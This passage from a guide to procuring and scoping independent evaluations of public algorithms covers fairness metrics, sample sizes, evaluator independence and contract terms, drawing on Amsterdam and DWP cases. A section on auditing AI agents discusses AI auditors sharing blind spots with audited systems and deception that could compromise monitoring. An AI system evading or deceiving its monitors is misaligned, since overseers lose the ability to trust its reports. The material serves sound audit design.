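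The record should also include the operating threshold, the data feeds, the screen that staff see and the procedure they follow. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria, likewise counts human oversight and monitoring as parts of the system in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*. Evaluators often leave these parts out. Davis and colleagues describe researchers who set out to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the models.

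Amsterdam's experience shows why the threshold belongs in the record. The city built a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and set the threshold at 0.56. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of recipients. When the model went live, it flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, concluded that the threshold was probably too low for real applications.

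Evaluators need a version number to match a good test result to the system in use. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP withheld the model's name and version from its public register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, citing a freedom of information exemption. It may have good reasons to keep details from fraudsters, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a published fairness result describes the current model or an earlier one. The full record therefore has to be available at least to the evaluator.

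### Turning a vague aim into a decision

Before Smart Check's pilot, Amsterdam promised in the Dutch Algorithm Register to determine afterwards "whether this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens". That aim is reasonable, but no one can test it as worded. Even the narrower question of whether the model was fair had several answers, as it did for COMPAS. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

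| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. More non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, even though each flag against them was more likely to be right, because the model flagged them so much more often. A model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once when the true share of cases worth investigating differs between groups.

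Amsterdam chose to measure the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, reasoning that needless investigations are a burden the city should spread evenly. An institution that cares most about flags being equally reliable for everyone would instead measure the share of flags that are wrong. Either choice is defensible if the institution makes it before seeing the results.

DWP's assessment of its own fraud model measured differences between groups well but had no acceptance criterion. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compared groups on how often the model referred them to a caseworker and how often the caseworker then refused the payment. It called a ratio between groups "notable" if it fell outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. Compared with applicants aged 35 to 44, those aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred, but their referrals were 0.58 times as likely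 to end in refusal. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and their referrals were about equally likely to end in refusal.

The nationality result raises the same problem as Amsterdam's table. Referrals were about equally accurate for both groups, which some people would call fair, but the two ratios imply that non-UK applicants were more than twice as likely to be referred and then cleared. In response, DWP decided to retrain the model and judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model in the meantime.

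That may have been the right decision. Caseworkers reviewed every referral, and the typical delay for people they cleared was one day. But the department had not said what result would make it stop. Its register entry provides for retraining if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but doesn't specify how large they must be. An earlier analysis, from February 2024, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that a citizens' rights watchdog looked into possible nationality discrimination, sought assurances from the department and took no further action. Without an agreed limit, critics and defenders can keep citing the same ratios indefinitely.

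A test also needs a criterion for the system's benefits. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department says that its wider controls prevented much more fraud. If it had set a minimum saving in advance, it would have been easier to judge whether the model justified the extra referrals. DWP has since sent MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November the department was also testing a model that picks existing claims for review. A trial is a good time to set limits, because stopping is still fairly easy.

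The institution should check that it has the data before it settles on a metric. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the people concerned have answered the relevant question. Too few of the applicants whom the model rated high-risk had filled in the optional equality questionnaire, so the department could measure only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs such systems may be "untestable for discrimination". An institution that finds the gap before the test still has a chance to collect the missing information for a random sample.

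For the imaginary county's benefits system, "is it fair?" might become "does the system recommend refusal more often for eligible applicants who need an interpreter than for other eligible applicants?" The metric is the difference between the two groups' false positive rates, and the acceptance criterion might be a difference of less than three percentage points. A ratio would be a poor choice here, because rates of 1% and 1.5% would breach DWP's range while rates of 40% and 48% would not.

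*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests setting the limit by looking at how unequal outcomes were before the system was introduced. Amsterdam made that comparison and found that its caseworkers had also made unequal errors, though in a different pattern, with women more likely than men to be wrongly investigated. An old process can be too poor a standard to copy, so the institution should also consider how much an error harms the person affected.

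The plan should state what the county will do after each possible result, including an unclear one. If the plan covers only a pass or a fail, the system will probably keep running unchanged after an unclear result. The person with authority to stop the system should sign the plan before the evaluator draws any cases.

### Choosing a test design

Four designs are common, and most evaluations of a system in use need at least two of them.

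| Design | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past cases | Error rates over thousands of real cases, at low cost and with no risk to anyone | How staff use the output; errors among people whom nobody ever checked |
| Staged field trial | The whole live process, on cases with known answers | The variety and true mix of real cases |
| Running beside human decisions | Whether the system does better than staff alone | What staff do once they see the output; cases that staff and system both get wrong |
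| Observing staff | Workarounds, time pressure, and how people respond to the output | Whether the output is right; how people behave when nobody is watching |

Replay depends on the labels, and an institution often knows the true answer only for people it chose to investigate. Amsterdam improved on its old records by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected. After the city adjusted the weights of its training cases, most of this gap disappeared in a further test on the same applications.

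In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, with hardly any improvement in how many were justified. The city shelved it that November. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal, because a low threshold would explain the extra flags but not their new pattern. A correction that works on the cases used to design it still needs to be tested on new ones.

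The pilot's design was also flawed because the model completely replaced the city's usual screening, which left no human result to compare it with. Running the two side by side would have allowed that comparison. When staff already use a system, a side-by-side comparison means hiding its output in a random share of cases, which may be unacceptable where the output protects people. The comparison also takes extra work, and someone has to settle the cases where staff and system disagree, because the staff decision may be wrong.

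The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends caseworkers a random sample of the requests that its model rates low-risk, mixed in with high-risk ones. Caseworkers are not told the risk rating or that a model made the referral. This lets the department look for fraud that the model misses, and reduces the chance that staff refuse a payment simply because a model flagged it. High-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be found fraudulent as those in the random sample. However, caseworkers decide which requests count as fraudulent, so any prejudice they share would affect the fraud rates for both groups.

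In a staged trial, the evaluator sends prepared cases through the live process, much as British police have tested face recognition with volunteers. For a benefits system, these would be invented applications whose correct outcomes experts had agreed on in advance. The weakness of this method is that invented applications tend to be tidier than real ones.

Observation covers what the other designs leave out. Davis and colleagues describe a study of when social workers kept their own risk scores and when they moved towards the algorithm's. Records of overrides are also useful, but hard to interpret alone. If the county's caseworkers follow 96% of recommendations, the system may be very good, or nobody may be checking the recommendations. An evaluator can tell which by giving staff some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

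### How many cases the test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system finds real cases equally well in two groups, and a gap between true positive rates of 50% and 60% would matter. Singh and colleagues give a general formula, which for groups of equal size becomes:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% two-sided significance, meaning that if the groups were equal, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The expression in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 1,560 cases per group.

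In the invented hospital from the first section, 5% of patients deteriorate, so each group would need about 7,700 patients to include 385 real cases. Even if the groups were the same size, the hospital would need about a year and a half of records.

The number of people needed for a test also depends heavily on the metric. Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether someone's income is high, comparing white and Black Americans. Detecting the 9-point gap in how often the model predicted a high income took 855 people. Detecting the larger, 11-point gap in true positive rates took 1,379, because only people who really had high incomes counted towards it. They advise treating all such numbers as rough approximations.

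Institutions often test far fewer cases, find "no significant difference" and conclude that the system treats groups equally. With 100 real cases per group, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 50% and 60%. If the observed rates are 52% and 58%, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data) runs from 8 points in favour of the first group to 20 points in favour of the second. This result is compatible with both equality and serious discrimination.

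To support a claim of near-equality, the evaluator has to reverse the burden of proof, as Singh and colleagues suggest for internal audits. The institution sets the largest gap it would accept, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. With a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end, and true rates of 55% in both groups, about 424 real cases per group give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 10 points. A 5-point limit requires about 1,700 per group. This costs more than a small test, but a lack of data counts against the system instead of in its favour.

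Small groups may never reach such numbers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes; five yes-or-no attributes make 32 subgroups.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* warns that some common ways of calculating confidence intervals also become unreliable in very small samples. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes calculating the smallest detectable disparity for each group size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone", where the data cannot reveal unfairness. With 100 real cases in each of two groups and a true positive rate of 50% in one, the smallest detectable gap is about 19 percentage points. The evaluator should report groups in the no-power zone as unresolved, not as passes.

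Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. If a system is perfectly fair and the evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons at 5% significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will make the system look unfair. The evaluator should therefore name in the plan the few comparisons that will decide the outcome and treat the rest as leads for further work.

Some errors must be very rare, such as false alarms from a camera that scans thousands of passers-by. If the true false positive rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no errors in 3,000 independent trials would be about 5% (0.999^3,000). An error-free test of 3,000 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each trial must use someone who should not trigger an alarm. If the plan allows for one error, the test needs about 4,750 trials for the same confidence.

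Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 3,000 trials, so the institution may prefer a longer test that allows a few errors. The trials also have to be independent. Testing 30 people 100 times each shows much more about those 30 people than about everyone else. DWP dealt with a similar problem by randomly picking one request from each claimant who had made several.

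### Systems whose answers vary

A generative system, which writes its answers, may answer the same case differently each time. Suppose two such systems each answer correctly 90% of the time over 400 applications. One always gets the same 40 wrong, and an evaluator can look for what those 40 have in common. The other has a one-in-ten chance of getting any application wrong, so an applicant's result depends partly on luck. An evaluator needs to run each application more than once to tell the two systems apart.

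Running each test case only a few times will miss much of the instability in an application's answers. If an application has a 10% chance of answering a case wrongly on each run, five runs have only a 41% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. A practical compromise is to run every case several times and a small random subset about 30 times.

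Running the same cases repeatedly does not replace testing new ones. Running 400 applications five times each produces 2,000 answers, but answers to the same application tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.6, the 2,000 answers estimate overall accuracy about as precisely as 590 independent ones would. The evaluator should also use the same settings as staff and, if staff see only one answer, score single answers rather than the best of five.

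### A specimen scope

The example below is for the county's benefits system, which recommends refusal when an application scores above 70. A false positive is an eligible applicant it recommends refusing. About 80% of applicants are eligible, so 750 applications from each group should include about 600 eligible people. If the true false positive rate is 3% in both groups, a sample of this size gives the system a better than 80% chance of meeting each of criteria A and B. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every file, the review will take about 1,000 hours in total.

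| Item | Agreed before the test |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 4.2, refusal threshold 70, current income-data feed, caseworker screen and written staff procedure. Appeals are out of scope. |
| Questions | How often does the system recommend refusing eligible applicants? Does it do so more often when they need an interpreter? Do caseworkers catch its mistakes? |
| Cases | A random sample of 1,500 applications from the past 12 months, 750 with an interpreter and 750 without. The evaluator runs them all through version 4.2. |
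| Labels | Two senior caseworkers decide each case from the full file, without seeing the system's output or the original decision. A third settles disagreements. |
| Staff exercise | 30 caseworkers each decide 20 prepared applications in a training copy of the system. Six of the 20 carry a wrong recommendation to refuse. |
| Criterion A | The false positive rate is below 5%, weighted to the real mix of applicants. The whole 90% confidence interval must be below 5%. |
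| Criterion B | The rate for applicants with an interpreter is less than 3 points above the rate for others. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must be below 3 points. |
| Criterion C | Caseworkers overturn at least 144 of the 180 wrong recommendations (80%). |
| If the system meets A, B and C | Keep it in use unchanged. The results become the baseline for monitoring. |
| If the whole interval for A or B is above the limit | Switch off refusal recommendations within five working days. Review the past year's refusals. |
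| If the interval for A or B includes the limit | A second caseworker checks every recommended refusal. The evaluator runs a larger test on new cases within six months. |
| If caseworkers miss C | Caseworkers must record their own decision before they see the recommendation. |
| Reported without a criterion | True positive rate, and results by age and sex, all with confidence intervals. |
| Changes | The supplier makes no updates during the test. The evaluator reports any departure from this plan. |
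| Signatures | The director of benefits, who has authority to stop the system, and the evaluator, both before sampling begins. |

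## Choosing an independent evaluator and running the procurement

The county with the benefits system now has a draft scope and needs someone to run the test. No kind of evaluator does every part of the work well, and the most independent kind, the public audit office, usually can't be hired.

### Kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Strengths | Likely conflicts | Can test | Cannot easily test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
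| National measurement laboratory | Careful measurement with documented methods | The state owns it, and public bodies are its customers | Error rates, especially of cameras and biometric systems | Whether a use of the system is lawful or wise |
| University team | New methods, and a reputation that depends on publishing | Research money or data from the supplier | Unusual systems, source code, questions without a standard test | Anything that needs the same service every year, because researchers move on |
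| Specialist audit firm | Speed and experience with similar systems | Repeat business; consulting sold to the same clients | Performance against defined criteria | Problems outside the criteria or missing from the client's data |
| Accredited certification body | A known procedure under outside supervision | The client picks and pays it, and can switch to another | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | How well one system works on one institution's cases |
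| Public audit office | A legal mandate, its own budget and a habit of publishing | Few, though it may be part of the same government | Records, compliance and sometimes the system itself | Private bodies outside its remit; systems it has not chosen to examine |

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the UK's national measurement institute. *Equitability Testing for LFR* (2025), a contract notice from the Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales, describes a four-month job in which NPL was to document a test method and measure how accurately and equitably live facial recognition works in operation. NPL's scientists are well placed to measure an error rate and its uncertainty, but they have no special authority on what police should do after a match. The Home Office's *The provision of metrology related services for assurance, evaluation and testing* (2024) records that NPL belongs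 to a government department, so it is independent of the police but not of the state.

University teams can take on questions that have no standard test. In 2020 pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screen job applicants, paid Northeastern University to examine how it built its models. Wilson and colleagues (2021) call this a cooperative audit, in which outsiders examine a company that has agreed to take part. The researchers had to work out protocols to protect their independence. Christo Wilson, who led the team, writes on his page *Algorithm Audits* that pymetrics did not know beforehand which tests they planned.

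A sound audit may cover little, as a later study shows. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers from three universities, including Northeastern, analysed more than 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics. More than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny. This doesn't prove the 2020 audit wrong, because that audit examined a method for building models, while the later study examined what happened to applicants years afterwards. But an employer that cited the audit as proof that its own hiring was fair would have been making an untested claim.

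Specialist firms work faster, usually against a fixed list of criteria. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of pymetrics under New York's law, covers governance and risk assessment as well as selection rates, and has a separate section on what was out of scope, which a buyer should read first. According to the audit summary that HackerRank publishes for its plagiarism detector, the auditor inspected documents, interviewed staff, watched parts of the company's own bias testing and inspected samples of the data. Such work can expose careless testing but is much less likely to reveal that the company's data left out the people the system treats worst.

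Public audit offices come closest to full independence. The Dutch auditors who found shortcomings in six of nine government algorithms had chosen the nine themselves, and New York's state comptroller did not need an invitation from the city department whose enforcement it criticised. Because these offices choose what to audit, an institution can suggest a system to its public auditor but can't rely on the auditor to test it every year.

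### Degrees of independence

An evaluator can be legally separate from its client and still have good reasons to please it. To judge how strong they are, the institution should ask who chose the evaluator, who pays it, who can stop or change its report, and what else it sells to the institution or the supplier. Often some answers suggest independence and others don't. For example, pymetrics chose and paid its auditor, but the contract gave pymetrics no power to edit the findings. A hospital might pay for an evaluation itself but hire a firm that earns most of its income from installing the supplier's software.

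Two purchases by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, show how an evaluator's other work creates a conflict of interest. The Home Office's *Biometric Technical Services* (2025) is a £13 million contract with the technology company CACI to design and test biometric services. Engineers have to test what they build, but CACI could not later give a third-party evaluation of its own designs. For *MBTP Technical Delivery and Assurance* (2022), the Home Office paid Ingenium Biometric Laboratories to help judge suppliers' bids and then test the preferred supplier's product. This is sensible work for a laboratory, but if Ingenium evaluated the product again three years later, a bad result would cast doubt on its earlier advice.

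Other professions have rules to protect auditors' independence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, payment should not depend on the result, and people should wait for a cooling-off period before moving between auditor and client. An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client. In other professions, the warning threshold is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI audit firms could always stay below it with so few clients available. An ordinary institution hiring an evaluator can ask bidders what share of their income comes from the AI system's supplier.

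In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes that cover more than people and money. The principal axis concerns who controls the auditor, the substrate axis the technical components that the auditor's tools share with the audited system, and the evidence axis who could have altered the records.

| Grade | Principal | Shared components | Evidence |
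|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review themselves | Same model, version, instructions, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited body hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that nobody can change later without detection |
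| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and checks that others can reproduce | Records with technical protection against fabrication from the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three axis grades, because anyone seeking an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. A regulator-appointed auditor would get 3 on the first axis, but its overall grade would be 0 if it ran the same AI model as the audited system and relied on that system's own reports. Most evaluations that an institution commissions can reach 2 at best, because the institution pays for them.

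The rule is a useful reminder that hiring an outsider is not enough, but it is crude. A 2 for evidence and a 2 for shared components may not give equal protection, and in Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations, grade 1 includes both very good and nearly useless audits. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they call their suggested minimum of 2 on each axis for high-risk systems a placeholder.

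Their scheme is meant for AI agents, which act with little supervision. They consider a conventional audit enough for a model that, like the county's, scores an application for a human to decide. But components shared with the supplier still matter if the evaluator uses AI. Suppose the evaluator had a language model label the 1,500 applications, and the supplier had built its system on the same model. Both might misread the same kind of payslip, and the test would then count the mistake as correct. The county's plan avoids this by having caseworkers decide the labels.

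Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it appears to. For *n* reviewers whose misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), Ghanem and Al-Bander use this formula:

effective number of reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes are worth fewer independent votes, by the same arithmetic that made 2,000 repeated answers worth about 590 in the previous section. In one experiment, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, 30 judges would be worth about 2.2. The judges were scoring generated text, so the figure may not carry over to audits, but a bidder who promises "nine independent AI reviewers" should have to show how often they miss the same errors.

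Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would find, using assumed rather than measured parameters. By their calculation, an internal team using a second AI agent from the same model family would find and report 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in the logs. This figure is the product of an assumed 60% chance that the team reports what it finds and a 9.9% chance that the agent catches the fault. The 9.9% assumes that 90% of the agent's misses share a cause with the audited system's. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. An outside firm with the same technology does only slightly better, at 8.9% in its worst case, while an internal team with different technology and well-protected records reaches 51.6%. The comparison is a good reason to ask bidders about their tools, but the percentages are too uncertain to use in a business case.

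### Certificates and assurance levels

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, can help an institution judge a certification body. It sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to those in the general standard for management-system certifiers (ISO, 2025). The extra requirements cover conflicts of interest, auditor competence, audit duration, follow-up visits, recertification, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) says that this certification market was new and needed specific competence criteria for its auditors.

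Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the standard addresses impartiality but not their other two axes. Even a certificate from a body that meets the standard covers only the supplier's procedures, so the county still has to buy the test.

Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence readers should have in an audit, and they describe four AI Assurance Levels. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their price estimates.

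| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What could still escape | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to the system, some private documents, the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access, staff interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
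| 3, high | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Independent verification down to the hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

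Much of this is a poor fit for a hospital or a county. The auditor of a frontier developer looks for dangerous capabilities and secret training runs, and examines the whole company. A hospital can't give anyone access to its supplier's training records, and those records wouldn't show whether its nurses respond to alarms. Even the lowest price would exceed most of the evaluation budgets shown below. Copying the labels would also mislead, since a level 2 audit of a supplier could leave the hospital's own use of the system untested.

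In every report, the evaluator should still state what it checked directly, what it took on trust and what kind of problem it could have missed. The county's report might read: "We ran version 4.2 on 1,500 applications. We relied on the supplier's statement that this is the version in use. We would not have detected errors in appeals." The reliance on the supplier's statement should concern the county, which could ask the evaluator to verify the version, as Brundage and colleagues expect at level 2.

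### What evaluations have cost

Published contracts give a better idea of the price for an ordinary institution.

| Work | Evaluator | Price | Length | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and equitability of live facial recognition, South Wales, 2025 | NPL | £140,400 including VAT | 4 months | Direct award |
| How pymetrics builds its hiring models, 2020 | Northeastern University | $104,465 | 4 months | Research agreement |
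| Automated penalties for jobseekers, Australia, 2024–25 | Deloitte | About A$440,000 | 6 months | Order from a panel of advisers |
| Attempts to fool a biometric enrolment kiosk, UK, 2022–23 | Ingenium | £300,000 | 9 months | Framework |
| Help with judging bids, then tests of the preferred biometric product, UK, 2022 | Ingenium | £149,000 | 6.5 months | Framework |

The kiosk figure comes from the Home Office's *Biometric Self Enrolment Kiosk PAD Tester* (2022), and the Australian one from CFO Dive. All five contracts cost very roughly £20,000 to £40,000 a month. Five contracts in three countries, for very different work, are a weak basis for a forecast, but a bid at a tenth of that rate for a comparable job probably omits something. The contract price excludes the institution's own labour, such as the about 1,000 hours the county's caseworkers would spend deciding labels whichever evaluator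 won.

### Sounding out the market and choosing a route

Before inviting bids, an institution can run a market sounding, in which it shows possible evaluators its draft scope and asks what they would change, what access they would need and how they would price the work. The Home Office did this for *Biometric Testing and Assurance (BT&A) Services* (2026), a planned £2 million purchase of independent testing for identity checks, including some already in use. Interested firms had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the details. Such an agreement may be reasonable when the details would help fraudsters, but it deters small teams and university researchers, and few institutions need one for a first conversation.

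For a separate contract to test ordinary IT systems, the Home Office planned to send firms an overview of its requirements in early January 2026 and hold an event later that month, partly to learn how they would price their bids. A county could do the same with a ten-page document and two hours of questions. It should give every firm the same answers and record their suggestions, because a firm that helps define the scope may steer it towards the one method it already sells.

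The next decision is whether to hold a competition. South Wales gave its contract directly to NPL, which the rules allowed because the price was below the relevant threshold. In 2024 the Home Office also awarded NPL a £1 million contract for measurement services directly, saying competition was "absent for technical reasons". Find Tender's *Provision of Science and Technology support* records another award to NPL for the same amount that November, after the buyer looked for capable suppliers and found only one.

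A direct award saves months, and a national measurement institute may be the only body able to do some work. But buyers can easily overuse this justification. Ingenium was already testing biometric products for the Home Office in 2022, though for different weaknesses. By 2026, eight suppliers had saved the Home Office's biometric testing notice on the tender site Stotles, although this doesn't prove they were competent to do the work. A buyer who claims that only one body can do the job should record which others it considered, and check again before the next test.

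A framework or panel is a list of firms that have already agreed to general terms, and using one falls somewhere between the two. Buying this way is quick, but the buyer has to check what the list was set up for. Australia's employment department ordered its review from a panel for "Management Advisory Services", and a firm can give good management advice without knowing how to test an automated decision system.

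### Choosing between bids

Some requirements should be conditions of entry, so that a bidder can't make up for a serious conflict of interest with a low price. The county could exclude any bidder that helped build, sell or run the system, has a financial interest in the supplier, or refuses the publication terms. It then scores the remaining bids on each criterion, using an invented scale of 100 points for illustration. The lowest price gets 100 and higher prices get proportionately less.

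| Criterion | Weight | University team, $160,000 | Consultancy, $240,000 | Audit firm, $110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for this system | 30% | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| Sample task | 30% | 85 | 50 | 70 |
| Named staff and their experience | 15% | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Independence beyond the minimum | 10% | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Price | 15% | 69 | 46 | 100 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 79 | 60 | 74 |

The university team wins. If the county raised the weight on price above about 28% and reduced the other weights in proportion, the audit firm would win with the same scores. The weight on price determines how much quality the county will give up to save $50,000, so the county should publish it before bids arrive.

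The sample task is the most informative part, because a well-written proposal may come from a sales team that won't work on the evaluation. The county could send each shortlisted bidder 300 invented applications with eight planted problems, such as a software update halfway through the records, a group whose outcomes are mostly missing, and a difference between groups that is too small to confirm or rule out with this sample. Bidders would get three days and a modest fee, so that small teams can afford to take part. The person who would lead the evaluation would have to present the answer.

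The county should count false alarms as well as real problems found. A bidder who finds seven of the eight problems and reports two that don't exist is more useful than one who finds all eight but issues thirty warnings in total. The best bidders will also say where the data can't support a conclusion, a skill the county will need when the results of the real evaluation are unclear.

Bidders should also disclose which AI tools they will use and who will check the output. Deloitte's review for an Australian government department shows why. The firm was hired to check the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers, including the structure of its code, against law and policy. In Deloitte (2025), a letter to the finance department, the firm said it had analysed the code with a ChatGPT-based tool that the client licensed and hosted. Near the end of the review, it also used AI to shorten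 a summary of a court case and complete citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed false academic references, and a newspaper asked about four of them in August 2025.

The letter attributes the problem to the AI tools used for publishing tasks and does not suggest that the code analysis was wrong. But readers could no longer take the rest of the report on trust, and that trust was most of what the department had paid for. Separately, running the tool on the client's own platform protects confidential code, but it also gives the client control over part of the evaluator's equipment.

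### Payment and control of the report

A fixed price suits a well-defined test and makes the budget predictable. But the evaluator keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it gains by testing less thoroughly once the work runs over. An agreed daily rate for extra work, with a ceiling, makes it easier to investigate unexpected findings.

Staged payments give the institution some leverage. pymetrics paid Northeastern University in three nearly equal parts: at signing, about a month into the work, and within 30 days of completion. In Australia, Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The refund was over A$97,000, about 22% of the price. The department would have had a stronger position if it had still held the money when the errors in Deloitte's report emerged.

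For the $160,000 bid, the county might pay $40,000 when both sides sign the test plan, $56,000 when the evaluator has collected the data, and $64,000 when the county accepts the report. Acceptance must depend on whether the report is complete and accurate, not on its verdict. A county analyst could check that the report covers every item in the plan, recalculate a sample of the figures and look up the references. If the county could withhold the last payment because it disliked a finding, the evaluator would have a reason to avoid findings the county might dislike.

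The Northeastern contract is a useful model for publication rights. The lead researcher alone decided how to do the work, and the university kept "full and final editorial control". pymetrics received any proposed publication at least 30 days in advance so it could check for patentable inventions and confidential information. It could not edit the findings or otherwise limit their circulation, and if it shared the final report, it had to share the full text.

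Two clauses need improvement before anyone copies them. The first required the university to remove whatever pymetrics identified as proprietary, which a company could use to remove embarrassing details. A lawyer or technical expert acceptable to both sides should settle disputes over what is proprietary within a fixed number of days. The second required the lead researcher to promise not to work for pymetrics's competitors. This protected the company's secrets, but the larger risk to independence is that an evaluator hopes for a job with the company it is evaluating. A cooling-off period before the evaluator could take such a job would help prevent this.

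The supplier should be able to correct facts but not findings. If the draft says version 4.2 went live in May when it went live in March, the evaluator should fix the date and check whether any result changes. If the draft reports a false positive rate of 7%, the supplier can point to a miscounted case, but it can't ask the evaluator to replace "7%" with "broadly acceptable". Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final report. The Northeastern contract went further and let pymetrics have its repairs described alongside negative findings. That is fair to readers as long as the original finding stays in full and nobody presents an untested repair as a success.

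The same limits should apply to the institution. It has often promised the public that the system works, so it may want to suppress a bad result even more than the supplier does. The simplest protection is a clause that lets the evaluator publish after 30 days, with personal data and real security details removed, whether or not the institution has approved the text.

### Changing the evaluator

An evaluator that returns every year knows the system better, but it may start to overlook the same problems each time, and it has a financial reason to avoid findings that could lose it the contract. The county could change evaluators after two full evaluations as a practical compromise, though the number two has no scientific basis. To keep the results comparable, the new team should first use the old method to reanalyse perhaps 200 old cases. If its answers differ from the previous team's, the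 county will know that later changes in the results may come from the new evaluator rather than the system.

This works only if the county owns the test plan, the labels and the analysis code. If only one laboratory has suitable equipment, the county can change the lead scientist instead and pay an outside statistician a few days' fees to review the report.

### When the client pays

These clauses don't answer the basic objection that whoever pays the evaluator can choose a friendlier one next time, and both of them know it. The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just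 below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

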